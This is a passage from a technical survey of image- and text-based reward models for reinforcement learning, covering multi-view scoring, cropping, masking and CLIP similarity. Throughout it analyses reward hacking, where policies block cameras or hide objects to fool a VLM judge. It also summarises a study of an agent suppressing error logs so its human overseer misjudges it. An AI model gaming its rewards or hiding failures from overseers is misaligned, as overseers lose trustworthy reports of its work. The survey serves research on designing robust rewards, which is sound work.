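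Averaging scores across cameras can also reward a policy for looking successful from only one of them. *RMTL* (Ateş, Kahraman and Topal, 2026) averages CLIP-style scores from six fixed cameras around a simulated arm that picks up a cube. The paper shows one moment at which the six scores differ substantially, and notes that the gripper can block a camera's view of the cube. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a policy that falsely raises one camera's score can raise the average by up to a sixth. Using the lowest score instead would remove that gain, but then one blocked camera could cause a real success to receive a low reward.

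The system Ateş and colleagues trained succeeded in about 98% of episodes, but this is little evidence of the cameras' effect because the system also used a separate text prompt for each stage of the task. When they used a single prompt for the whole task, training failed with six cameras as well as with one.

Tu and colleagues let the reward model process two views together before it gives a score, so that it can use the clear view where the other is blocked. They adapted Robometer separately to four simulated tasks, and its progress estimates had 41% to 69% less error than the average of two single-view estimates. When the model had one camera, adding the line of sight for each image patch, calculated from the camera's position, reduced the error by 14% to 27%. Tu and colleagues note that knowing a camera's position cannot recover what an obstacle hides from it. With two cameras, most of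 the improvement came from processing the views jointly.

These results measure accuracy on recorded rollouts, with one training run for each comparison. The real-robot recordings contained no failures, and nobody has yet trained a policy on the rewards. A model can be accurate on recordings and still wrongly reward behavior that a policy would find during training.

In *MVR*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained policies for simulated humanoid robots. They combined each task's ordinary reward with a score for how well videos of the robot matched a text description, and filmed each selected episode from one of four directions chosen at random. They report that going from one view to four raised the average return by 96 to 98 points out of a possible 1,000 in running, sitting and a task called "slide".

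Those gains match a comparison with the camera at 90 degrees, which was not the best single camera for any of the three tasks. Compared with the best one, random views gained 33 points for sitting and 77 for "slide". For running, the camera at 180 degrees alone scored 875 points, while random views scored 749. With three runs per setting and spreads that often exceeded 100 points, the results don't show that four views beat a well-chosen one. They do suggest that designers who use random views don't have to guess which camera suits a task. For sitting, for example, the side cameras worked best because they show the distance between the robot and the chair.

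Cameras on a robot can show what its arm hides from a camera across the room. *Multiview Progress Prediction of Robot Activities* (2026) combines views from cameras on a robot's head and arms, and its multi-view model estimated progress better than single-view models. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a multi-view reward model partly because some progress is visible only from the wrist. After they adapted it to a new task with one demonstration, a real robot's success rate rose from almost zero to 95% in about 150 attempts, or roughly an hour. This shows that a multi-view reward can work in practice, but it doesn't show how much the extra views contributed.

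### Do stronger reward models see depth?

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger VLMs than Gemma-3 as the only source of reward. The tests covered 40 tasks in four families of simulated environments and on a real robot, and every policy started from random actions. Policies reached a 50% success rate on 7 tasks with GPT-5 as the reward model, and on at most 5 with a Gemini model. In most of the failures with these models, policies received high scores but had little true success.

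The researchers also reviewed 100 rollouts by hand and assigned each failure one main cause. For GPT-5, the most common cause, at 42% of failures, was detecting a success that the images contradicted. The same cause accounted for 38% of failures for Gemini 3 Pro and 35% for Gemini Robotics-ER. The models treated a blocked view of an object as evidence that the robot had lifted it, and a gripper near an object as evidence of a grasp. Policies learned to create such views by positioning the objects or the camera.

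This repeats the 2017 exploit with a machine as the rater. The policies had a wrist camera and an outside camera. The reward models probably received both views too, since the analysis mentions events they missed because the gripper blocked the wrist camera. If so, a second view was not enough to keep the model from misreading the scene. However, the study does not measure depth errors separately, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are now a generation old.

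Policies can score highly without succeeding for reasons other than depth or blocked views. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained on a VLM's yes-or-no verdicts earned increasing reward on a nut-assembly task without ever completing it. The cause was frequent false positives, which could have many sources.

Schroeder and colleagues trained their own reward model, SOLE-R1, on videos that included failed and partly failed attempts, with written reasoning about what had changed between frames. Policies trained with it reached 50% success on 24 of the 40 tasks. Only 9% of the reviewed failures came from the model wrongly detecting success. When they trained a version only on near-expert videos, some of them partly reversed, policies exploited it more by hovering near objects, lining up with them or blocking the camera's view of a failure.

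### Hiding the evidence

Blocking the view is a different exploit from misjudged depth, because it can work even if the reward model measures every visible distance correctly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard hypothetical example, an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for an environment free of messes. The robot might disable its own vision, cover the messes with something it can't see through, or hide from people who could point out new ones.

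The robot's reward depends on something being absent from the image. If the reward is minus the number of visible messes, covering a mess with a sheet earns as much as cleaning it up and may take less effort. A reward for something being present, such as a cube in a gripper, is less vulnerable to this trick. Blocking the view raises that reward only if the reward model treats the hidden part as a success, as GPT-5 did when it classified a hidden object as lifted.

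Suppose a reward model gives 0.9 for a visible success, 0.1 for a visible failure and 0.4 when the hand hides the object. A policy that keeps the object visible and succeeds with probability p earns 0.1 + 0.8p on average, which is less than it would earn by hiding the object when p is below 0.375. Early in training, when successes are rare, the policy therefore earns more by hiding the object and may never get the practice it needs to succeed.

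*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) works through a similar calculation for a person who judges an agent by a text log. The agent is installing software and can suppress the error messages. If the installation fails silently, the person may believe that the agent never tried, which looks better than a failure. Let p_H stand for the person's suspicion that a silent log hides an error, and r for the penalty that the person attaches to hiding one. In this example, even when installing openly is truly best, training favours suppressing the messages if

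p_H < 5/(5 + r).

With r = 5, hiding benefits the agent whenever suspicion is below one half. More suspicion or a larger penalty can remove the incentive to hide, but the person may then also mark down an honest agent whose log looks the same.

The observed cases are less extreme than the cleaning robot example, and none involved a robot covering up a mess or switching off a camera. The 2017 hand blocked the raters' view of an object it had not grasped, and some of Schroeder and colleagues' policies hid failures from a reward model. The results also don't show that any policy represented the camera or the rater as something to deceive. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring movements more common, and some of those movements happened to block the view.

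A designer could score every blocked view as a failure. In the example above, lowering the score for a hidden object from 0.4 to 0.1 removes the gain from hiding it. But hands also block cameras during genuine grasps, so the policy would lose reward for attempts that were going well. SOLE-R1 has a milder form of this problem. It tends to give low scores when it can't tell whether the robot has grasped an object, which makes it harder to exploit. But some policies then received too little reward for near misses to learn the task.

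## Cropping and masking the image before it is scored

Designers sometimes remove part of an image before scoring it, so that the policy cannot gain reward by changing that part. *Perceptual Reward Functions* (Edwards, Isbell and Takanishi, 2016) describes an early system that does this for a reward based on a goal image.

The method compares a goal template T_G, which shows the finished task, with an agent template T_A, which shows the current situation. A function H prepares each image. It draws the tightest outline without dents (the convex hull) around all the pixels that are not black, then crops the image to the smallest upright rectangle that contains this outline. It skips the crop if the whole image is black. The software then rescales one crop to the size of the other and describes both by a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG). To do this, it measures how brightness changes between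 neighbouring pixels, divides the image into cells, counts how strongly the edges in each cell run in each direction, and joins the counts into one long vector. The reward F depends on the Euclidean distance D between the two vectors:

D = ‖H(T_A) − H(T_G)‖ and F = e^(−D).

A perfect match gives a reward of 1, and the reward approaches 0 as the distance grows. HOG features do not encode colour or texture, so a goal made in a paint program can represent a scene in a game. The crop is meant to cancel differences in position and scale. Edwards and colleagues treat these differences as a matching problem and do not discuss agents that exploit them, but the crop also changes which behaviour is rewarded.

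### Why hiding an object can beat misplacing it

Suppose the goal image is a 20 × 20 white square on a black background, and the reward is minus the number of pixels that differ from it. If the agent's square is s pixels to the side of the goal square, with s no more than 20, then 20s pixels are wrongly white and 20s are wrongly black, for a total of 40s. At 20 pixels, the squares no longer overlap and the difference reaches 800, where it stays however much farther away the agent's square is. An all-black image differs from the goal in only 400 pixels.

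An agent whose square is 50 pixels from the goal therefore gains nothing by moving it to 40 pixels away, but gains 400 by covering it or pushing it out of view. Showing the square scores higher than hiding it only when it is within 10 pixels of the goal. A 30 × 30 square centred on the right spot also scores worse than no square at all, because its size makes 500 pixels differ.

Cropping to the object reverses this. The misplaced square becomes a 20 × 20 white image, identical to the cropped goal, so the difference is zero. The black frame has no content to crop to, so it is shrunk to 20 × 20 and differs from the goal in all 400 pixels. Hiding the square now gets the worst possible score.

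The drawback is that every white square earns the full reward, whatever its position or size. The agent can't gain by enlarging the target, but the designer also can't use this reward to make it approach the target, because approaching changes only the target's position and size in the frame. To account for position, the designer can add a separate penalty for the distance between the centre of the crop and the goal position. A missing object has no centre, so it needs its own penalty, at least as large as the one for the worst visible position.

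The reversal also depends on comparing pixels. A solid white square that exactly fills its crop has no edges inside it, so its HOG features are all zero, like those of a black frame. With the 2016 reward, hiding this square would again carry no penalty. A margin of a few pixels around the crop would fix that, and most real objects have edges inside their outlines anyway.

### Two games and a robot face

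Edwards and colleagues trained agents on three tasks and compared their reward with one computed from the program's internal variables. In one, the video game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. The researchers used a black screen as the goal because a finished game has no bricks left. The agent trained with this goal reached a final score close to the best possible. The agent that earned 1 per brick did worse, but its performance had dropped during training, which the researchers attributed to a poorly tuned learning rate.

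A black goal image contains no edges, so this reward roughly measures how many edges have disappeared from the agent's screen. In Breakout, the agent has few ways to remove edges except breaking bricks. A robot with the same reward could increase it by covering the objects or turning the camera to a blank wall.

In Flappy Bird, the player steers a bird through gaps between pipes, and the goal picture shows the bird in a gap. The software slides the goal picture across the screen and crops the window that correlates best with it. The agent again outscored the one trained on internal variables. But in both games the agent collects reward at every step until it dies, so even a poor measure of similarity would encourage it to stay alive, as Edwards and colleagues point out. They played the games themselves and confirmed that the screens with the highest and lowest rewards made sense. This check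 shows that the reward tracks the goal, but not how much of the agent's skill came from the reward.

The last task was to make a simulated robot face look happy or surprised. The templates were images of motion, with recent motion shown brighter. The agent learned both expressions from goals made with the same simulated face. With goals made from videos of people, it still learned to widen its mouth for happiness and raise its eyebrows for surprise, although its training on happiness never converged. None of the three tasks included a run without the crop.

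*Cross-Domain Perceptual Reward Functions* (Edwards, Sood and Isbell, 2017) replaces the crop and the HOG features with two neural networks, one for the agent's image and one for the goal, that learn what to compare. The reward is the dot product of their outputs. Training pushes the reward for a matching pair at least 1 above the reward for a mismatched pair. The goal can then come from a different domain than the agent's image. In a maze with coloured rooms, the goal was a photograph of a hand signing the first letter of the correct room's colour.

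For images of the agent in a room it had to reach, the hand-sign reward identified the correct sign 98% of the time, but an agent trained on the reward did well in only one of two test mazes. The reward was also positive in the hallways, and the researchers suspect that the agent stayed there. They had trained the networks only on goal images, so the networks had not learned to give hallways a low score. A learned comparison can ignore position where position does not matter, but unlike with a crop, the designer can't tell by inspecting it what else it ignores.

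### A fixed crop of the workspace

The simplest crop is a rectangle that the designer chooses once for each camera. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses one in HIL-SERL, a system that trains real robots on tasks such as pushing a memory card into a motherboard. HIL-SERL crops every camera image to the area of interest and shrinks it to 128 × 128 pixels before a success classifier decides whether the robot has finished the task.

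With a fixed crop, the policy can't earn reward from anything outside the rectangle, such as a similar object at the far end of the table. The crop also preserves detail. If a slot is 30 pixels wide in an image 1,280 pixels wide, shrinking the whole image to 128 pixels leaves 3 pixels for the slot. Cropping to a width of 256 pixels before shrinking to 128 leaves 15 pixels, which may be enough to tell a card that is fully in from one that is nearly in.

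An object's position and size within the cropped rectangle still affect the score, so the designer can reward them and the policy can exploit them. A hand in front of an object looks the same in the crop as in the full image. Cropping also lets the policy hide objects by moving them outside the rectangle. If the task is to clear a table and the crop shows only the table, sweeping everything onto the floor looks as good as putting it away. On a wrist camera, the rectangle moves with the hand, so the policy still influences what the crop shows.

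HIL-SERL's policies reached 100% success on tasks with objects ranging from memory cards to timing belts, after one to six hours of training on each task. Luo and colleagues mention cropping the images as a step in setting up the cameras, but the success rate doesn't show that the crop helped, because the robots also learned from demonstrations and from people who took over when the policy went wrong.

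### A crop that follows the object

An object detector can draw a box around the target in each image, so that the reward model sees only what is inside the box. This extends the white-square remedy to scenes without a black background. If the software rescales the box to a standard size, the policy gains nothing from enlarging the target, centring it or changing what lies behind it.

The reward now depends on the detector as well as the reward model. If the detector labels the wrong object, as it often did in Hu and colleagues' search for a toy duck, the reward model may correctly score a picture of the wrong object. The designer must also choose a score for images in which the detector finds nothing. If that score is higher than the score for a visible failure, the agent can again get a higher reward by hiding the target.

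The window search in Flappy Bird is a simple form of this crop. It is also prone to false matches because it always picks the best match on the screen, so a single patch that happens to resemble the goal can cause one. If each of 1,000 window positions independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a good false match, 63% of screens would contain at least one.

Flappy Bird also shows that the box should include the objects that define the goal. The goal picture contains both the bird and the pipes, so the crop preserves the bird's position relative to the gap but not the gap's position on the screen. A crop around the bird alone would look the same whether the bird was in the gap or about to crash. A reward for putting a cup on a shelf likewise needs a box that includes the shelf.

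### Masking out the robot

A mask removes chosen objects from the image and leaves the rest in place. This is useful with goal images because the robot often fills much of the picture. If the goal image shows the arm at rest beside a neat row of cubes, a policy can raise the similarity to the goal image by returning the arm to that position without touching a cube.

*Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels* (Haramati, Daniel and Tamar, 2024) removes the robot's arm from the comparison between the current image and the goal image. The simulated robot pushes coloured cubes to the places shown in the goal image. A network converts each image into a set of "particles", each with a position, a size and a description of the patch of image around it. The researchers discard the background particle, then use a classifier to filter out particles that do not belong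 to cubes. To train the classifier, they labelled the particles in 20 images, which took five minutes. The reward pairs up particles that look alike in the two images and penalises the distance between them, a measure known as the Chamfer distance.

Policies trained on this reward succeeded in 76.5% of episodes with two cubes and 58.0% with three. When the reward used the cubes' true positions, the success rates were 96.8% and 91.9%. Haramati and colleagues attribute the gap to noisy particles and to cubes that are hidden from a camera. Both sets of policies acted on camera images, so the comparison measures how much success falls when the reward is also computed from images. It doesn't measure how much the filter helps. The filter also removes the arm's position from the reward calculation, so this reward can't train the robot to move out of the way when it has finished.

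Masking out the arm does not reveal what is behind it, and the distance formula can even give a better score when a cube is hidden. The formula adds the average distance from current particles to their matches in the goal image and the average distance from goal particles to their matches in the current image. Suppose each cube produces one particle. A green cube is already in place, and a red cube's goal is 30 pixels from the red cube and 10 pixels from the green one. Each average is then (30 + 0)/2 = 15, and the total is 30.

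If the arm covers the red cube, the current image shows only the green cube, which is in the right place, so the first average falls to 0. The red particle in the goal image has to pair with the green cube 10 pixels away, so the second average is (10 + 0)/2 = 5. The total has fallen from 30 to 5 although the red cube has not moved. Haramati and colleagues average the reward over several views, so an arm would have to hide the cube in every view to get the full benefit. They describe hidden cubes as a source of noise, not as something their policies exploited.

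Masks can also reduce the weight of pixels without removing them, as Jiang and Lu's centre weighting does in Minecraft.

### Averaging over random crops

A program that draws pictures with CLIP's guidance adjusts lines or pixels to raise the CLIP score for a text such as "a cow". Because it controls the whole image, it can find faint patterns that score highly without looking like a cow. Such a pattern may work only when it lines up in a particular way with the grid of patches into which many versions of CLIP divide an image. A common countermeasure is to score many random crops of the picture and average the results:

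r = (1/K) Σ g(Tₖ(o)),

where o is the picture, Tₖ is the k-th random crop, resized to the reward model's input size, and g is the reward model.

Suppose one pattern adds 0.30 to the score at one alignment out of 64 and nothing at the others, while a recognisable cow adds 0.05 at every alignment. On a single fixed view, the pattern can add six times as much as the cow. Averaged over all 64 alignments, it adds less than 0.005, about a tenth of what the cow adds. The program has to draw new crops at each update, since otherwise it could fit separate patterns to the few crops it reuses.

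Random crops lose some information about where things are in the picture, and small ones may miss the target. They also don't stop exploits that work at any alignment. Several cows spread over the canvas may score better than one, because more of the crops contain a cow. Averaging should help, given the arithmetic, but measuring how much it helps with a given reward model requires training runs with and without it.

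### When the agent chooses the crop

The evidence for fixed crops, object crops and masks comes from systems that always used them, so the claim that they help is supported mainly by argument rather than by comparisons with and without them. Some controlled comparisons exist for agents that choose their own crop, where the policy can also use that choice to raise its reward.

*A2-RL* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2017) trains an agent to crop photographs attractively. The agent starts with the whole photograph and changes the crop rectangle in steps of 5% of the image's size until it selects a stop action. After each step, it gets a reward of 1 if a separate network gives the new crop a higher aesthetic score and −1 if the score is lower, minus a small penalty for time. It also gets a penalty of 5 whenever one side is more than twice as long as the other.

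Li and colleagues also trained an agent without this last penalty. They compared both agents' crops with crops made by people, using intersection over union (IoU), the area two rectangles share divided by the total area they cover. On a set of 348 photographs, the average IoU was 0.663 with the penalty and 0.572 without it. It was also lower without the penalty on the two other datasets they tested. This is probably because the aesthetic network gives high scores to some long, thin crops that people would not choose, but the comparison measured only agreement with people, not the network's scores.

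More recent agents crop images to see better. A VLM that answers questions about a large photograph may call a tool that cuts out a rectangle and enlarges it. According to *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), this is one of the most widely used tools for such models. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a useless crop is rewarded as much as a useful one whenever the answer is right. *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) adds that a model that can't yet use the tool well loses reward by trying, so it may stop before it has learned. A skilled model needs a reason to limit its calls, because each one takes a lot of computation. The paper therefore adds a separate reward for learning to use the tool.

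*CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often crops were useful when two models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, answered questions about small objects in large photographs. Among correctly answered questions, only 57% for DeepEyes and 43% for Pixel-Reasoner had at least one crop that showed an object from the question. The models could often do without the crop because they still had the full photograph and a list of possible answers. When the researchers blanked out, replaced or removed DeepEyes's crops, its answer changed in only about 5% of cases.

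CodeV, the paper's own model, is trained with a reward that scores its crops directly. A second VLM receives the question and each crop, but not CodeV's reasoning. It gives the crop 1 if it clearly shows at least one object from the question, 0.5 for a partial match and 0.25 for no match. The training reward uses the average of these scores, so CodeV can't accumulate reward by taking more crops, and a correct answer counts for more than good crops. CodeV and DeepEyes both answered 84.8% of the questions correctly, but CodeV gave a correct answer with a relevant crop on 68.0% of the questions, compared with 49.7% for DeepEyes.

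Those two models differ in more than their rewards, so a fairer test starts from the same model and changes only the reward. With a reward for correct answers alone, the model averaged 67.5% on perception tests and 51.2% on reasoning tests, and it drifted towards answering without cropping. With the crop reward added, it averaged 69.7% on perception and 54.2% on reasoning.

### Oversized crops

A crop of the whole photograph always contains the target, so a judge that checks only for the target can't detect this shortcut. Hou and colleagues call such crops "lazy". To discourage them, they train the model to imitate examples with small, precise crops before reinforcement learning. They also say that the judge checks whether the object is the main content of the crop, but the only criterion in the printed prompt is whether a relevant object is clearly visible, with no mention of size. One of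 the paper's examples of poor tool use ends with a crop of 7,000 × 4,000 pixels from a photograph of 7,680 × 4,992, or 73% of its area.

The 0.25 reward for a crop that misses is another possible loophole, because even a pointless crop may earn more than no crop. The number of tool calls fell during training, so the model does not seem to have relied on this loophole in practice. The initial imitation training may have helped prevent it. When the researchers skipped that training, the model either exploited the crop reward or, once they added penalties, stopped writing code. No experiment removes only the rule against large crops, so its effect is unknown.

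Crop size is easier to control in computer screenshots, where the designer knows the exact box around the button or menu that the agent has to find. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) rewards each crop for its IoU with that box, with a weight of 0.25 compared with 0.30 for the correct answer. If the target fills 1% of the screen, a crop of the whole screen has an IoU of 0.01. But IoU also penalises useful context, such as the text around a button, which often helps to identify it. A crop twice as wide and tall as the button scores 0.25.

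Yao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Look Beyond Screens*, try to allow for context. Their reward for the sequence of crops is

R_crop = C · clip(max uⱼ − P_rep − P_reg − 0.05K, 0, 1),

where C is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, uⱼ is the IoU of crop j with the target's box, and K is the number of crops. P_rep charges 0.2 each time a crop nearly repeats the one before it, up to 0.4. P_reg charges 0.2 if the last crop overlaps the target less than the first did. This reward has a weight of 0.3, while a correct answer earns 1. If the target covers less than 5% of the screen, the model earns another 0.2 for a correct answer with any crop that contains the target's centre.

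The researchers acknowledge that a broad crop can earn this bonus. For a target that fills 1% of the screen, a correct answer and a single crop, the two terms give:

| Crop | IoU | 0.3 × R_crop | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the target | 1.00 | 0.285 | 0.2 | 0.485 |
| Twice the target's width and height | 0.25 | 0.060 | 0.2 | 0.260 |
| The whole screen | 0.01 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.200 |
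| No crop | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A crop of the whole screen thus earns 0.2 more than no crop, although the model has already seen the whole screen. A crop with sensible context earns only 0.06 more than the whole-screen crop.

Yao and colleagues trained the same model with several combinations of rewards and tested each version on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests locating targets in screenshots, and PerceptionBench, which uses other kinds of images. With rewards only for the correct answer and its format, the model scored 79.19% on ScreenSpot-Pro and 40.87% on PerceptionBench. The scores rose to 79.25% and 41.63% with the crop reward, to 79.70% and 43.26% with the bonus as well, and to 80.39% and 45.07% with a further reward for well-ordered written reasoning.

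The penalty for large crops therefore made little difference by itself, and the bonus that large crops can earn made a larger one. The differences are small, and the results don't include any measure of variation between runs. They cover accuracy but not crop size, so they don't show whether the model stopped making oversized crops. The researchers also didn't test the penalties for repeated crops and falling overlap separately.

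Another of their experiments suggests why oversized crops are a waste. They edited the record of a second model's earlier steps and asked the model to answer again, always with the original screenshot available. It answered 81.15% of the ScreenSpot-Pro questions correctly when the record contained enlarged crops, 68.8% when it contained the same crops at their original size, and 70.6% when it only described where the crops were. The tool enlarges a crop up to four times, but to no more than 4 million pixels. A crop covering most of a 4K screen already exceeds that limit, so the tool can't enlarge it.

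## Scoring images against a text description

A crop or mask controls which pixels reach the reward model. If the goal is a sentence, the model must then score how well those pixels match it. Raw CLIP similarity measures this poorly because it depends mostly on what is in the scene, so images that differ only in progress on the task get almost the same score.

The likely cause is CLIP's training, which taught it to match about 400 million internet images to their captions. CLIP can usually match a photograph of a kitchen to its caption without detecting whether the microwave is open, because most of the other captions describe unrelated subjects such as beaches, dogs or football. A robot's reward model must instead distinguish between images of the same kitchen that differ only in the position of the microwave door.

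Huang and colleagues tested this by altering matched pairs of recorded behaviour and instructions so that the behaviour no longer fulfilled the instruction. They negated the instruction, reversed the recording, swapped the order of two subtasks or left one out. The similarity scores stayed high. An agent that has to pick up a tool and then fix a machine might therefore earn reward just for picking up the tool. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned reward for falling off cliffs.

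### Projecting onto the line between two prompts

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues propose a correction called goal-baseline regularisation in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*. Besides the goal prompt, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", the designer writes a neutral one, "a humanoid robot". Let g and b be the vectors for these two prompts and s the vector for the image, all of length 1. Let proj(s) be the point closest to s on the straight line through b and g. The reward is

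R = 1 − ½‖α·proj(s) + (1 − α)·s − g‖²,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. With α = 0, this is the ordinary cosine similarity. For other values, it helps to split the formula into two parts, which is possible because the step from s to proj(s) is at right angles to the line:

R = 1 − ½‖proj(s) − g‖² − ½(1 − α)²‖s − proj(s)‖².

The first squared distance measures how far the image is from the goal along the line. The second covers everything else in the image. An α of 0.5 reduces the second distance's weight to a quarter, and an α of 1 reduces it to zero.

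Suppose, for example, that each vector has three coordinates: how clearly the image shows a humanoid robot, whether the robot is kneeling, and everything else. Let g be (0.96, 0.28, 0) and b be (0.96, −0.28, 0). An image of a kneeling robot in poor light has the vector (0.20, 0.10, 0.97), and an image of a standing robot in good light has the vector (0.25, 0, 0.97). The raw similarities are 0.220 for the kneeling robot and 0.240 for the standing one, so the standing robot scores higher because of better lighting, even though the task is to kneel. With α = 1, the kneeling robot scores higher, at 0.984 to 0.961. The ranking reverses at an α of about 0.27.

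The correction reduces the reward for showing a robot clearly, because both prompts mention a robot. It can't remove the reward for anything that moves the image along the line, such as a crouch that CLIP confuses with kneeling. The line may also leave out details that matter, so Rocamonde and colleagues don't set α to 1. They found that most intermediate values worked better than 0 or 1.

### Humanoid poses, textures and model size

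The same 2023 paper trained a simulated humanoid robot on eight tasks, each described in one sentence. The robot learned to kneel, sit in the lotus position, stand up, raise its arms and do the splits, each with a 100% success rate. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of rollouts and never managed to stand on one leg or cross its arms. One researcher judged 100 rollouts per task and counted a rollout as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of the time steps.

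These results used raw similarity without the correction (α = 0). Raw similarity can evidently be enough when the pose dominates the image and looks different from the alternatives. A robot with its arms crossed looks much like one that is just standing, and the researchers suspect that CLIP could not tell such poses apart. They think standing on one leg may be physically impossible for this robot because its feet are round.

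CLIP also needed images that resembled its training data. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the robot knelt successfully in 36% of rollouts. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. In MountainCar, a simple simulation in which a car has to climb a hill, training failed with the default line drawing. With a textured hill and car, it reached 100% success for most values of α.

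Model size mattered even more. The robot never knelt successfully when trained with three smaller CLIP models, but it succeeded in every rollout with the largest one available. Agreement between the reward and human labels improved smoothly with model size, so it did not predict this jump. Goal-baseline regularisation also improved agreement, mostly for small models, but the researchers could not show that it made the robot better at kneeling.

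In a blog post about *VLM-RM*, Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023) report that early experiments with smaller CLIP models produced some behaviour that looked like reward hacking, but that it disappeared with larger models. They say it is an open question how well such rewards withstand stronger optimisation.

### Competing prompts

The reward model can also compare the goal prompt with other prompts. *MineDojo* (2022), the paper that introduced MineCLIP, turns the similarities into probabilities with a softmax and subtracts the level expected from guessing:

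p = exp(s_G/τ) / Σ exp(s_k/τ) and r = max(p − 1/N, 0).

Here s_G is the similarity between the video and the goal prompt, the sum runs over all N prompts including the goal, and the temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the score. *RL-GPT* uses 31 competing prompts, so its chance level is 1/32. *FOUNDER* (2025) uses the same formula for a baseline.

Suppose the goal is "shear a sheep" and the other prompts are "hunt a sheep", "milk a cow" and "hunt a cow". With τ = 0.01, the rewards for three scenes might be:

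| Scene | Shear a sheep | Hunt a sheep | Each cow prompt | p | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty field | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0 |
| A sheep in view | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| The agent shearing a sheep | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.48 |

If better lighting raises all four similarities by the same amount, p doesn't change. This removes any exploit that improves the match to every prompt equally, but an object still earns reward by merely being present, because two of the four prompts don't mention a sheep. MineCLIP's staring agents exploited this kind of reward. Adding "look at a sheep" and "a sheep in a field" to the prompts would lower the reward for a sheep in view to 0.08, if both matched as well as the goal prompt. The best competing prompts therefore mention the same object but differ in what happens to it, and they help only if the model can recognise that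 difference.

*MineDojo* also compares this reward with the plain probability p. Agents trained with the subtraction succeeded in 83.5% of cow hunts, compared with 0% without it. They succeeded in milking a cow 64.5% of the time, compared with 8.6% without it, although the first figure is uncertain because its spread was 37 points. Subtracting a constant does not change which image scores highest, so the benefit may come from no longer rewarding the agent for every uneventful step.

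### Thresholds

*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) uses the same softmax but gives a reward of 1 if p exceeds a threshold β and 0 otherwise. With β = 0.6, having the sheep in view gets a reward of 0 and shearing it gets 1. The agent can no longer collect small rewards for partial matches, but it also gets no guidance until p exceeds β, and any failure that exceeds β gets the same reward as a success.

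The researchers trained agents to find, lift and move objects in a simulated house, and to open apps on a simulated Android phone. The true reward rose with the computed one, though a gap remained. They saw no reward hacking within their training budget, meaning that the true reward never fell while the computed one kept rising. Enlarging the VLM from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters made it more accurate and the agents more successful. Prompts that described the finished state, such as "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android", worked better than commands such as "Open [TASK]", perhaps because captions usually describe what an image shows.

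A threshold can also be applied to the raw score. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) subtracts 21 from MineCLIP's smoothed score, replaces negative results with zero and multiplies by 0.005, so a score of 25 gives a reward of 0.02. Unlike competing prompts, a fixed threshold does not adapt to the scene, so a background that raises the score can push a failed attempt above it.

Huang and colleagues set their threshold from examples of success. If 95% of true successes should pass, they choose the similarity that 95% of the recorded successes reach. They then subtract the share of time steps f on which the signal fired during the previous policy's rollouts:

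r = max(1[score ≥ q] − f, 0),

where q is the threshold and 1[...] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. If "climb the ladder" fired on 40% of steps, it now earns 0.6, while an instruction that fired on 2% of steps earns 0.98. Each instruction pays only once.

In Minigrid, a simple grid world, one agent's score improved from 12.4 to 31.2 with the threshold and one-time reward, and to 37.5 when the frequency term was added. In Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, the score rose from 9.4 to 10.7 with the threshold but fell to 8.0 with the frequency term. The frequency term doesn't distinguish false alarms from events that really are common. Calibrating the threshold on successes limits how many successes it misses, but not how many failures it accepts.

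### Comparing changes instead of images

Subtracting the first frame removes whatever stays the same during an episode. Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, introduced this approach as ZeST. It takes the change in the image vector since the first frame and measures its similarity to the change from a starting description to the goal. Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, write the version for text as

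r = (F(oₜ) − F(o₀)) · (L(x) − L(x₀)),

where F encodes images, L encodes text, oₜ is the current image and o₀ is the first one. The prompt x describes the task, such as "open microwave", and x₀ describes the reverse, "close microwave".

Suppose the three coordinates of an image stand for the room, how far the microwave is open, and the position of the robot's arm. The first frame is (5, 0, 1), and the change in text is (0, 2, 0). Opening the microwave gives (5, 1, 1). The room cancels out, so the change in the image is (0, 1, 0) and the reward is 2. If the arm moves without opening the door, giving (5, 0, 4), the reward is 0.

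In real image vectors, a large arm movement may also shift the "open" coordinate a little. If waving the arm changes the vector by (0, 0.4, 10), the score is 0.8. ZeST's cosine version divides by the length of the change, which reduces this score to 0.04. But it also gives a perfect score of 1 for opening the door just enough to change the vector by (0, 0.01, 0), because that change points in exactly the right direction.

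Cui and colleagues tested ZeST by selecting the 25 best-scoring frames from recordings of a simulated kitchen robot and counting how many showed the goal. With CLIP and goal photographs from the same scene, 90.8% of the frames showed it. The share fell to 60.7% with internet photographs, 41.9% with drawings and 9.8% with text, while random selection would have given 11.4%. Text reached 46% for one of the doors but at most 8% on the other five tasks. The researchers also say the method is sensitive to a robot arm blocking the view and unsuited to goals defined by position.

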